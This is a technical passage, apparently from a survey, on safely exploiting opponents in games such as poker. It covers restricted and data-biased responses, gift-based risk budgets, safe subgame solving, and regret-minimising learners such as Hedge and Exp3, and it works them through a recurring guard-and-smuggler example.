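where free(I, a) is the probability she chooses for herself. With no observations, P(I) is zero, and the player prepares for the worst. Johanson and Bowling tested four rules for the weight, each with a maximum, P_max, that plays the role of p:

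- P_max after a single observation;
- P_max after ten observations, and zero before that;
- a weight that rises in a straight line to P_max over the first ten observations;
- P_max × n/(s + n) after n observations, with s = 1 in the experiments.

The first rule removes the invented calls but still relies on as little as one observation, and it still overfitted. The other three rules did not overfit, even with P_max = 1. With only 100 or 1,000 hands, the straight-line rule won very little extra from the opponent, but for P_max below 1 its responses became only slightly easier to exploit. It also produced useful responses from self-play data, although data from games against Probe worked better.

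The rule n/(s + n) has a Bayesian justification. Johanson and Bowling proved that the data-biased response has the highest expected payoff when an adversary can add up to s invented observations to the real ones at each information set. For example, the guard may have seen the smuggler use A once and B nine times. With s = 1, the adversary can raise the estimated frequency of A to 2/11, or 18%. This is still below 25%, so the guard always stands at B. With s = 3, the adversary can raise it to 4/13, or 31%, and the guard keeps to his minimax policy.

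This reasoning assumes the real observations came from a fixed policy, so it gives no protection against a smuggler who uses B for ten nights to lure the guard away from A. The proof for restricted Nash responses doesn't apply either, because it assumes an opponent who is free for a whole hand, while here the smuggler may have to follow the model at one decision and be free at the next. Li and Huang use this form of response and check its safety by computing the exact exploitability of each policy before playing it, which is possible because their test games are small.

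### Games too large to solve at once

Programs for very large games usually search only a few moves ahead and use a value function, typically a neural network, to estimate the value of the remaining play. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý combined this kind of search with the restricted Nash response. In the hands where the opponent must follow the model, she follows it only up to the search limit. Beyond that limit, the value function estimates the result of good play by both sides.

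The main difficulty comes when the program starts a new search partway through a hand, because it has to allow for an opponent who could have played differently earlier. Standard methods add a choice at the start of the new search that stands in for those earlier options. They work well for keeping exploitability from rising, but a restricted response raises it on purpose, so the program has to calculate exactly how much it rises. In one small example, the player's true expected payoff in the hands where the opponent is free was −3, but two standard methods gave −3.5 and −2. Milec and his co-authors instead include the parts of the game already searched in every new calculation. This makes each search longer than the last, which is manageable in poker but not in a long game like Stratego.

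In Leduc hold'em, their responses could win more than twice as much as the most profitable minimax policy while their exploitability stayed close to zero. At p = 0.5, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain, although the theoretical bound allows the two to be equal. Errors in an approximate value function weakened this protection, and exploitability sometimes exceeded the gain against nearly optimal opponents.

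They also tested a version with no protection, which approximates a plain best response, against SlumBot, a publicly available program for no-limit hold'em. It won 1,774 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 137, compared with 1,388 for local best response. This result shows how much a known opponent can lose in a full-sized game, but not how well the robust version would do there.

A value function that assumes good play doesn't account for mistakes the opponent makes beyond the search limit. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, replace it with a short list of complete policies for the rest of the game. Each player picks a policy from their own list at the search limit. In the hands where the opponent must follow the model, the opponent's list contains only the model. This more than doubled winnings in poker and Battleship against opponents who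 erred beyond the limit. The player's protection depends on the lists, because the opponent's best reply may be missing from the opponent's list.

### Opponents with interests of their own

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who does what is best for herself also does what is worst for the player. In other games, the two can differ. In the earlier variant, for example, the smuggler earns 1 at either unguarded gate, while the guard still loses 3 at A and 1 at B. The table gives the guard's expected loss to the careless smuggler and to two smugglers who know the guard's probabilities, one who wants to get through and one who wants to hurt him.

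| Guard's probability of standing at A | Careless smuggler | Self-interested smuggler | Hostile smuggler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 |

Standing at A 51% of the time beats the cautious policy against both the careless and the self-interested smuggler but nearly doubles the loss to a hostile one, so the choice between the two policies can't be reduced to a single number for exploitability.

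*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) presents a method with two parameters. The first, w, is the assumed probability that the opponent follows the prediction. Otherwise, she is assumed to see the player's policy and do what is best for herself. The second parameter limits how far the player's worst-case payoff may fall below the most he can guarantee. With no limit, the guard should stand at A 51% of the time until w reaches about 0.89, and then always stand at B. If he allows no fall at all, he should stand at A 75% of the time, whatever the value of w.

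The older methods can fail in such games. If the opponent has a move that gives the player the same low payoff whatever the player does, all policies have the same worst case, and the ε-safe best response is the best response to the model. With a restricted Nash response, putting more weight on the model can lower the player's payoff against the model, because the equilibrium may jump to one that is worse for the player.

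Damer and Gini tested the methods over runs of 100 rounds, using simple predictions based on past frequencies. In a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors with some shared interests, their method learned within 10 to 20 rounds that an opponent was self-interested. It then earned more than the restricted Nash response did with the same weights. Against a hostile opponent, the methods that limited the worst case quickly fell back to the cautious policy, while the version without that limit did worse than the restricted Nash response.

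*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) covers games with any number of players. The player best-responds to the others, each of whom is hostile with some probability δ and otherwise does what is best for herself. If the player has models of the others, replacing the hostile behaviour with those models gives a version of the restricted Nash response for these games. Ganzfried proved that a safe equilibrium always exists, but computing one is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

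In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers approach a one-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. In the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves 90% of the time, while the cautious policy is always to swerve. As in the guard's game, the safe policy stays at the equilibrium up to a threshold, here δ = 0.1, and then jumps to the cautious policy. In another game, where a defender guards one of three targets, the safe policy is neither the equilibrium nor the cautious one for δ between 0.314 and 0.569.

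Ganzfried's exact algorithm took an average of 3.8 seconds for two players with 25 actions each, but nearly eight minutes for three players with five each. A faster approximation took under two seconds for three players with 25 actions each, with average errors of 0.06 to 0.09. The experiments measured only speed and accuracy, not how much the policies would earn against irrational opponents. The definition assumes that each hostile player acts alone, so two opponents who coordinated could do more damage than it accounts for.

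## Exploiting an opponent safely over repeated play

A player using an ε-safe best response takes the same risk in every game. In repeated play, a player can sometimes risk only what the opponent has already given away. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, asked when a player can leave the minimax policy and still expect at least the value of the game per round against any opponent. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), they had earlier conjectured that such safe deviations were impossible, but their later work disproved this.

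### Gifts

Safe exploitation depends on gifts from the opponent. An opponent gives a gift when her policy is not a best response to one of the player's minimax policies, so the player earns more than the value of the game by using that minimax policy. For example, a poker opponent gives a gift when she folds an unbeatable hand.

In the original game, the smuggler can give the guard no gifts. While the guard uses his minimax policy, he loses an average of 0.75 a night at either gate, so he never gets ahead, even against the careless smuggler. If he leaves that policy for one night, a smuggler who knows his method can choose the gate where the guard's average loss is now more than 0.75. From the next night on, the smuggler can choose gate A at random with probability 1/4, which makes the guard lose an average of 0.75 a night whatever he does. The guard's average loss over all the nights then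 stays above 0.75, so he has no safe way to exploit the careless smuggler, however long he has watched him.

The smuggler can now also take a footpath, in which case the guard loses 0.2 wherever he stands. A competent smuggler never takes it, so the value of the game is still −0.75. If the smuggler does take it, the guard loses 0.55 less than he would at that value, and he can risk that amount the next night. His worst-case expected loss may then rise to 1.30, so the probability p that he stands at A can be as low as 0.567, the solution to 3(1 − p) = 1.30. If the smuggler uses A that night, the guard's expected loss over the two nights is 0.2 + 1.3 = 1.5, which equals the worst-case expected loss from two nights of minimax play.

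### Why a player should not risk lucky winnings

A player who is ahead might seem able to risk the winnings, but this is unsafe if they came from luck. Suppose the guard plays the original game for two nights, and the smuggler uses A both times. On the first night the guard uses his minimax policy. Three times in four he is at A and loses nothing, which is 0.75 better than the value. If he risks that 0.75 on the second night, he can stand at A with probability 0.5, and his expected loss rises to 1.5. One time in four he is at B on the first night and loses 3. He then has nothing to risk, so he uses the minimax policy again and expects to lose another 0.75. His expected total is

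0.75 × (0 + 1.5) + 0.25 × (3 + 0.75) = 2.06,

instead of the 1.5 he could have guaranteed. He gave back his good luck but had no way to recover from the bad.

The solution is to count only expected winnings. After each round, the player works out what the policy would have earned on average against the action the opponent took, ignoring how the player's own random draw turned out. The player keeps a budget k, which starts at zero and changes by

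kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + u(xₜ, yₜ) − v,

where xₜ is the player's policy and yₜ is the opponent's action. If every policy xₜ is kₜ-safe, the budget can never become negative, because the most the player can expect to lose relative to the value is the amount in the budget. The final budget is the sum of u(xₜ, yₜ) − v over all rounds, so the player's expected total is at least T × v after T rounds. The argument makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses her actions, so it also covers an opponent who adapts.

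Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ in how they use the budget. In every round, Risk What You've Won in Expectation (RWYWE) plays a kₜ-safe best response to its model of the opponent. The table shows this rule for a guard who believes the smuggler prefers B.

| Night | Smuggler's route | Budget before | Guard's probability of standing at A | Guard's expected loss | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
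| 1 | Footpath | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2 | B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 3 | B | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 4 | B | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.30 |
| 5 | B | 1.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.74 |
| 6 | B | 1.74 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 2.32 |
| 7 | A | 2.32 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.07 |

Once the guard has left the minimax policy, he loses less than 0.75 each time the smuggler visits B, which adds to the budget. By the seventh night, a single gift lets him stand at B all night. When the smuggler goes to A that night, the guard loses 3, but his total loss of 5.18 is below the 5.25 that minimax play allows. The rule is fragile early on, because one smuggler visit to A on any night from the second to the sixth would have used up the budget and returned the guard to minimax play.

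Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible (BEFEWP) plays a best response only when the budget covers that response's full exploitability. Until then, it plays the minimax policy that does best against the model. The guard would need a budget of 2.25. Under minimax play, only the footpath adds to the budget, so he would have to wait until the smuggler had taken it five times. A third algorithm, Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation (BEFFE), saves its budget until it is large enough to cover best responses for the rest of the match, by which time the player's model is based on more data.

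In Kuhn poker experiments, Ganzfried and Sandholm found that the more aggressive safe algorithms won significantly more than a player who only chose among minimax policies. Against strong opponents who changed their play, all the safe algorithms did better than an unrestricted best response.

### Counting gifts when cards are hidden

The budget is harder to calculate in poker because a hand shows only what the opponent did with one set of cards, not what she would have done with others. The algorithms therefore assume that she would have played a best response everywhere except in the moves the player saw. If she called a bet with the jack in Kuhn poker, for example, they count that call as a mistake and assume she would have played a best response otherwise. This underestimates some gifts, so the player may exploit her less than would be safe, but never more. This version also requires the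 player to see the opponent's cards at the end of every hand.

McCracken and Bowling's 2004 algorithm used a similar budget but added a small unearned allowance each round, such as β/t in round t. With β = 0.1, the allowances add up to 0.52 over 100 rounds and 0.98 over 10,000. This would let the guard test a pattern without waiting for a gift. But Jeary and Turrini point out that the algorithm is proved safe only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. In a match of fixed length, the player can end up below the value of the game. Müller and colleagues study learning algorithms that accept a constant total loss for the same purpose. The algorithm in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps a set of policies that very probably contains the opponent's true one, and guarantees only with high probability that the expected payoff is above the minimax payoff.

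### When the minimax policy is only approximate

The budget rule needs an exact minimax policy, which nobody has for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever policy x₀ the player starts from:

v′ = min over y of u(x₀, y).

They call an algorithm prime-safe if it guarantees at least v′ per round, and they adapted all three of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms to this benchmark. They report that the adapted algorithms performed well in simplified forms of poker.

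Suppose the guard has miscalculated and stands at A with probability 0.7. His worst-case expected loss is 0.9, so the new benchmark v′ is −0.9. Each night the smuggler uses B, the guard expects to lose 0.7 and adds the difference of 0.2 to his budget. After 11 such nights the budget is 2.2, and he can safely stand at B all night, because the worst case there is a loss of 3, which is 2.1 below the benchmark.

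Most of that budget exists because the guard's own error lowered the benchmark. That error accounts for 0.15 of the 0.2 he gains each night, and only 0.05 is an improvement on the true value. If the smuggler goes to A on the twelfth night, the guard's total loss is 10.7. That is within the prime-safe limit of 10.8, but an exact minimax policy would have lost only 9. Prime-safety therefore protects a player from doing worse than before, and how useful this is depends on how good the starting policy was.

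### Re-solving part of a game safely

Programs for large card games often compute a rough policy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint, and then work out the part they have reached in more detail during play. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that this is risky when information is hidden, because the best play in one part of the game can depend on what would have happened in parts that play never reached. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm) shows that re-solving the end of a game can produce highly exploitable policies in some games.

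The guard's game shows the problem. We can treat the guard's choice as a subgame that starts after the smuggler has secretly picked a gate. If the blueprint has the smuggler pick A a quarter of the time, and the guard assumes the smuggler follows it, the guard expects to lose 0.75 at either gate. Always standing at B therefore looks as good as the minimax policy, although it loses 3 to a smuggler who switches to A.

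Safe subgame solving prevents this with the added choice described in the previous section. For each hand she might hold, the opponent can play on or take the payoff she could have got against the blueprint. In the guard's game, the smuggler can take 0.75 at either gate instead of playing on. If the guard always stood at B, a smuggler at A would play on and get 3. The guard can hold the smuggler to 0.75 at both gates only by standing at A three-quarters of the time. In general, if the opponent can get no more with any hand against the new policy than she could against the blueprint, re-solving cannot increase exploitability.

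The same approach can exploit a model of the opponent. Computing a restricted Nash response to a new model requires solving the whole game again, which is too slow during play in a large game. Safe Exploitation Search (Liu and colleagues, 2022) solves only the part that play has reached, using the opponent's actions so far to predict her cards. However, *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) objects that its policies may not always be safe or increase winnings.

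Ge and colleagues propose a standard they call adaptation safety, under which a program should be no more exploitable when it tries to exploit its opponent than when it doesn't. They consider the usual standard too strict because a program for a large game is already exploitable before it adapts to anyone. Their algorithm, OX-Search, searches for more profitable play that meets their standard.

Like prime-safety, adaptation safety compares a program with its own starting policy, but it doesn't allow extra risk on account of past gifts. The guard who starts at 0.7 could choose any probability from 0.7 to 0.9, since his worst-case loss there is at most 0.9. He could not move further towards B, however often the smuggler had used it. A poker program has more freedom to adapt, because it can often change its play in many situations without increasing its worst-case loss.

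### Checking each exploit before playing it

Confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR), which Li and Huang published in July 2026, drops the requirement that gifts offset risk. Instead, the user sets a limit on exploitability, and the program checks every policy against that limit before playing it. The limit was 0.15 chips per hand in the main Leduc hold'em tests, where each player starts a hand by putting in one chip. The method has four steps.

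1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in each of 12 types of situation, defined by the betting round, the strength of her cards and whether she faces a raise. Since her cards are often hidden, the program divides each observation among the cards she might hold.
2. Compare each frequency with equilibrium play, and treat a difference as real only if the whole confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
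3. Build a model from the confirmed differences and solve for a restricted response to it, using a value of p between 0 and 0.9.
4. Compute the response's exploitability with an exact best-response pass. If it is above the limit, discard the response and try a lower p.

Step 2 uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true frequency. An ordinary 95% interval would give too many false alarms if the program checked it after every hand. The program watches 30 frequencies and allows a 5% chance of any false alarm during the whole match.

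The model also understates each weakness. Suppose a minimax opponent would fold 20% of the time in some situation, and the interval for the actual opponent's folding rate runs from 35% to 55%. The model then uses 35%, which is 15 percentage points above the minimax rate, although the midpoint of the interval is 25 points above it.

As with the restricted Nash response, safety doesn't depend on the model being right. The expected loss stays within the limit, apart from small numerical errors, even if the opponent knows the policy and adapts to it. But this guarantee is weaker than securing the value of the game. Over 800 hands, a limit of 0.15 chips per hand allows an expected shortfall of up to 120 chips, while Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms allow none.

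Li and Huang tested six methods for 800 hands against each of 24 scripted opponents, with ten runs per opponent. Half the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the others strayed slightly from equilibrium play at every decision. The yes-or-no gate in the table tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of the hands and switches to a full best response once those hands are profitable. Gains are in chips per hand above the value, measured over the last fifth of the match.

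| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 | – |
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | 11 | not computed |
| Restricted response, fixed p = 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge (ceiling) | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |

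CS-RNR won about six times as much as the gate, but only 18% of the ceiling. The gate lost money to three opponents because it kept running trials that lost money without giving a conclusive result. The coin toss won slightly more than CS-RNR but far exceeded the limit.

Adjusting p during play added little here, since a fixed p of 0.5 earned almost as much and also kept exploitability below 0.15. The check is useful because nobody has to guess a suitable p in advance. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248.

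Li and Huang tested the limit against opponents that tried to trick the program. A decoy opponent plays with an obvious weakness until the program exploits it, then switches to a best response. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while the same program without the limit lost 1.25. Against an opponent that played a best response from the start, CS-RNR's worst expected loss on any hand was 0.063 chips, compared with an average of 1.79 without the limit. Across all 36,000 hands, including similar tests in two other small games, the expected loss never exceeded the computed exploitability by more than the allowance for numerical error.

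A budget based on gifts protects against decoys in another way. A smuggler who uses B for ten nights to lure the guard away from A has given no gift, so a guard who started with the minimax policy and an empty budget keeps that policy. If the smuggler uses the footpath as a decoy, he takes a loss first, and the budget prevents him from recovering more than he lost.

CS-RNR's check takes little compute in Leduc, where a best-response pass takes 3 milliseconds and solving for the response takes 6.6 seconds. In a game too large for an exact pass, the check would need an upper bound on exploitability. Attackers such as local best response do not provide one. Li and Huang leave the extension to full-sized poker to future work.

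### How long it takes to confirm a weakness

Small deviations take a long time to confirm. According to Li and Huang, it takes about a thousand observations to establish that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%. A match of 800 hands gives only 40 to 155 observations of each type of situation. In tests, CS-RNR acted against only one of the 12 opponents with small deviations after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Two of the responses it adopted in the longest matches lost chips, but only about 0.002 per hand.

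Large weaknesses can also go undetected if they rarely come up. In a version of Leduc with five card ranks, Li and Huang tested three opponents who made glaring mistakes in a rare situation. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each, but CS-RNR won nothing in 800 hands because it had too few examples to learn from.

Matches against people are often even shorter. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) note that these matches last a few hundred hands at most. They also found that even in Kuhn poker, a player could not expect to reach the most profitable response in a small number of hands.

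Playing more hands doesn't always make a model of the opponent more accurate. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, studies when a model of an unchanging opponent approaches her true policy. Guo (2026) notes in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that such guarantees assume that play reaches every relevant situation and that different policies produce distinguishable data. Poker often fails the second condition because a player who folds doesn't show her cards.

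Suppose an opponent faces a bet 1,000 times, with 500 strong hands and 500 weak ones. She calls with 450 of the strong hands and 200 of the weak ones. If the player looks only at hands where she showed her cards, she appears never to fold, and more data only make this wrong estimate more precise. However, the player knows from the deck how often she should hold each kind of hand. Subtracting her calls from those expected totals shows that she folded 50 strong hands and 300 weak ones.

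The subtraction works only if the player sees every hand in which the opponent didn't fold, so the player must keep checking or calling until the cards are shown. The player can lose a lot by doing this with weak cards. Guo therefore limits how far the worst-case payoff may fall below a guaranteed level, and calculates how often a policy within that limit can reach the situation being studied. If the player can reach it half as often, confirming a weakness takes about twice as many hands. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many. Some situations can be reached only if the player accepts some risk. For these, when the permitted risk is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of hands needed.

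Guo tested this approach with a million simulated hands against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round. The program could guarantee a 43% larger gain against that opponent than it could using public actions alone. In another test, the opponent called and folded with the wrong cards, although the public actions looked normal. The program detected this in all 30 runs and raised no false alarms against a control opponent.

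## Regret guarantees against an unknown opponent

Unlike the safe methods described so far, which exploit an opponent only after building a model of her play, regret-minimising algorithms need no model. They keep a running total of the loss each action has caused, or would have caused, and shift towards actions with lower totals. Their guarantees limit external regret whatever the opponent does. Below, there are K actions and T rounds, and losses lie between 0 and 1 except in the guard's game.

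### Why the learner must randomise

Suppose a learner follows a deterministic rule, such as always taking the action with the lowest total loss so far. An opponent who knows the rule can predict the next action and assign it a loss of 1 and every other action a loss of 0. Over T rounds, the learner loses T. Only one action has a loss in each round, so the total losses of the K actions add up to T, and the best action has lost at most T/K. The regret is therefore at least T(1 − 1/K), or 6,667 for three actions and 10,000 rounds. The opponent can run the learner's rule in advance and write down the whole sequence of losses, so even an oblivious opponent can cause regret that grows in proportion to T.

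In the guard's game, the smuggler does this by always using the unguarded gate. If the guard stands at A on a fraction f of the nights, he loses an average of f + 3(1 − f) per night. Against the same choices by the smuggler, he would have lost f per night by always standing at A, or 3(1 − f) by always standing at B. His regret per night is therefore the larger of f and 3(1 − f), which is at least 0.75 for any f.

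### Hedge

Hedge is the standard randomised learner when the learner has full information, meaning that it sees the loss of every action after each round. If L(a) is the total loss of action a so far, Hedge plays a with probability

x(a) = exp(−ηL(a)) / Σ_b exp(−ηL(b)),

where η is a learning rate. With η = 0.03, an action that has lost 10 more than another is about three-quarters as likely, and one that has lost 100 more is a twentieth as likely.

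The proof of its regret bound follows the sum of the weights exp(−ηL(a)), which starts at K.

1. In each round, every weight shrinks by a factor exp(−ηℓ(a)), where ℓ(a) is that round's loss. The sum shrinks by the average of these factors under the learner's probabilities. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, that average is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the learner's expected loss in the round.
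2. Over T rounds, the sum therefore falls to at most K exp(−ηM + η²T/8), where M is the learner's total expected loss.
3. The sum is also at least the weight of the best action, exp(−ηL\*), where L\* is that action's total loss.
4. Combining the two bounds and taking logarithms gives

M − L\* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

A low learning rate makes the first term large because Hedge is slow to drop bad actions, and a high one makes the second term large because Hedge overreacts to recent losses. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln K / T), which gives a regret of at most √(T ln K / 2). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.03 and the bound is 74, or 0.0074 a round, compared with a bound of 173 for regret matching. With 1,000 actions, Hedge's bound rises only to 186.

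No algorithm can do much better than Hedge in the worst case. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides which of two actions has a loss of 1, while the other has a loss of 0. Every learner's expected total loss over 10,000 rounds is then 5,000. But the better action's total averages about 4,960, because the tosses rarely split evenly. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 40, while Hedge's bound for two actions is 59.

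### What low regret secures in a zero-sum game

With hindsight, the best fixed action does at least as well as the minimax policy x\* would have done against the same moves. If v is the value of the game and R the bound on regret, then

total loss ≤ Σₜ ℓ(x\*, yₜ) + R ≤ −vT + R,

because the minimax policy never expects to lose more than −v a round. The learner therefore earns at least v − R/T a round on average, and for Hedge the shortfall R/T shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof works for any sequence of losses, so this guarantee also covers an adaptive opponent.

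The guard can lose up to 3 per night, which triples the regret bound for two actions to 177 over 10,000 nights. With Hedge, he can therefore expect to lose at most 7,677, compared with 7,500 under minimax play. If the smuggler uses A on only 1,000 of those nights, always standing at B would lose 3,000, so the guard can expect to lose at most 3,177 with Hedge, which is at least 4,323 less than under minimax play. Exploiting the careless smuggler always carries some risk because he gives no gifts, but Hedge limits that risk to 177 in extra expected losses.

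### Exp3 and the cost of seeing less

Hedge needs the loss of every action. The guard can work these out, since his own loss shows which gate the smuggler used. But a poker player sees only one path through the game tree and doesn't know what would have happened after a different bet. Seeing only the result of the chosen action is called bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a player sees only the result of the arm they pull.

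Exp3 runs Hedge on estimated losses. If the learner plays action a with probability x(a) and loses ℓ(a), the estimate for a is ℓ(a)/x(a), and the estimate for every other action is zero. These estimates are correct on average. For example, an action with a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 0.1 gets an estimate of 5 one time in ten and zero otherwise. But single estimates can be far off, which makes the last term of the regret bound larger:

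regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

With the best learning rate, the bound is √(2KT ln K), or 257 for three actions and 10,000 rounds. That is 2√K times the bound for Hedge, so with 100 actions the lack of information raises the bound twentyfold.

This bound applies to pseudo-regret, which *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) distinguishes from expected regret. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the single action that does best on average over all runs. Expected regret compares it with whichever action does best in each run, which is a harder standard when the opponent adapts. Pseudo-regret is enough to secure the value of a game, because the minimax policy is the same in every run. Exp3.P, a variant, keeps the regret in a single run to order √(KT ln K) with high probability, even against adaptive opponents.

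### When the losses are in fact random

If the opponent uses the same mixed policy in every round, each action's loss is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, which researchers call the stochastic case. Let Δ be the gap between the average losses of the best action and another one. Over T rounds, the learner needs to try the worse action about (ln T)/Δ² times to tell them apart. Each try adds an average of Δ to the regret, so the total is about (ln T)/Δ for each inferior action. With a gap of 0.1, and ignoring constants, this is 92 after 10,000 rounds and 138 after a million. Over the same range, regret of order √T grows from 100 to 1,000.

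A learner that prepares for the worst may therefore explore far more than it needs to. With full information, this is easy to avoid. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) credits Mourtada and Gaïffas with showing that Hedge with a decreasing learning rate has regret of only order (ln K)/Δ in the stochastic case and keeps the usual worst-case bound.

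Under bandit feedback, the learner has to keep trying actions that look bad in case they have improved. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) gave the first algorithm, SAO, with good regret bounds for both stochastic and adversarial losses. It starts with a method for stochastic losses, tests whether the losses look stochastic, and switches to an adversarial method if they don't. Its regret is of order (ln T)² in the stochastic case and √T, up to logarithmic factors, in the adversarial case.

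Auer and Chiang's algorithm, SAPO, reduces regret in the stochastic case to order ln T. To keep regret this low, it can only rarely try an action that it has set aside, so each test of that action is unreliable. SAPO therefore switches to Exp3.P for the rest of the game only after a number of tests of order ln T have failed. Its pseudo-regret in the adversarial case is of order √(T ln T).

Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF uses the same update rule whether losses are stochastic or adversarial. Hedge's probability of playing an action falls exponentially as the action's losses grow, while Tsallis-INF's falls roughly as the inverse square of the action's estimated extra loss. In the stochastic case, if an action's mean loss exceeds the best action's by Δ, Tsallis-INF plays it in round t with probability about 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, that adds up to about (ln T)/Δ² tries, roughly the number needed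 to keep checking the action.

Auer and Chiang also proved that if an algorithm's stochastic pseudo-regret grows more slowly than (ln T)² by some fixed power of the logarithm, its expected regret against some adaptive opponent must grow faster than √T. Their proof uses rewards instead of losses and considers two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise.

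Suppose the learner's stochastic regret is of order ln T. The proof divides the game into on the order of ln T phases, each three times as long as the one before. The learner can try the second action only about ln T times in all, so in some phase it expects to try it only a few times. At the start of that phase, the opponent raises the second action's chance of a reward from 3/8 to 5/8. With substantial probability, the learner doesn't notice and misses a gain proportional to the length of the phase, which can be made much longer than √T. If the learner does start trying the second action more often, an adaptive opponent lowers the chance back to 3/8 before the learner can benefit.

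SAPO's bound is consistent with this result because pseudo-regret lets gains in some runs offset losses in others. SAO almost reaches the limit, so guaranteeing low expected regret against adaptive opponents adds about one factor of ln T to the regret bound in the stochastic case, or about 9 at 10,000 rounds.

### Protecting a baseline

A player who can guarantee the value of the game may not accept even a small risk of loss. The relevant measure is then baseline regret, which is the player's total loss minus that of a designated safe policy, here the minimax policy. The aim is to keep baseline regret within a constant while keeping overall regret, measured against the best fixed policy, near √T.

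With full information, where the learner sees every action's payoff after each round, it can keep its regret against a baseline action very low with only a modest increase in its regret against the others. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) cites a result by Hutter and Poland in which the learner gives each action a prior weight ρ, and its regret against that action over T rounds is at most of order √(T ln(1/ρ)). Suppose the baseline has a weight of 0.9999 and two other actions split the rest equally. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the regret bound is about 1 against the baseline and 315 against each of the others. With equal weights, it would be about 105 against all three.

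Phased Aggression, which Even-Dar and colleagues introduced in 2008, does the same with any baseline policy. Müller and colleagues describe it as mixing the baseline with a regret-minimising learner, such as Hedge, whose regret is at most R.

1. Play the learner's policy with probability α and the baseline otherwise, starting with α = 1/R.
2. After each round, calculate how much more the baseline has lost than the best fixed policy since the current phase began.
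3. When the difference exceeds 2R, start a new phase. Double α, up to a maximum of 1, and restart the learner.

In phase k, the algorithm follows the learner a fraction α = 2^(k−1)/R of the time and the baseline otherwise. The learner can lose at most R more than the baseline, so the phase adds at most αR = 2^(k−1) to the baseline regret. A phase ends only when the best policy has beaten the baseline by more than 2R. The learner is within R of the best policy, so by then it has beaten the baseline by more than R, and the mixture has gained at least αR = 2^(k−1) over the baseline. Before phase k, the completed phases have therefore gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−2) = 2^(k−1) − 1. Phase k can lose at most 2^(k−1), so the total baseline regret is at most 1.

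The table applies this to the guard over 10,000 nights, with R = 177. The last column assumes that the smuggler visits A every tenth night.

| Guard's method | Highest expected loss to any smuggler | Highest expected loss to the careless smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax policy | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Phased Aggression | 7,501 | about 5,750 |
| Hedge | 7,677 | 3,177 |
| Always B | 30,000 | 3,000 |

The guard risks a single unit of loss and saves about 1,750 against the careless smuggler. He would save much more with Hedge alone, because the threshold of 2R is high. The minimax policy loses 0.45 more per night than always standing at B, so each phase lasts about 780 nights, and the guard doesn't follow Hedge completely until after night 6,000.

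### Why bandit feedback makes a baseline expensive

Lattimore proved that this trade-off is not available under bandit feedback if the baseline is a single action. If the worst-case regret against one action is B, the worst-case regret against some other action is at least of order KT/B. An algorithm with constant worst-case regret against one action therefore has worst-case regret proportional to T against another.

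A rough calculation for two actions shows why. Suppose the other action is either better or worse than the baseline by ε. The learner must try it about 1/ε² times to tell which. If it is worse, each try loses ε, so a learner who may lose only B can try it at most B/ε times. When ε is below 1/B, that is too few tries to tell. If the other action is better by almost 1/B, the learner misses a total gain of about T/B.

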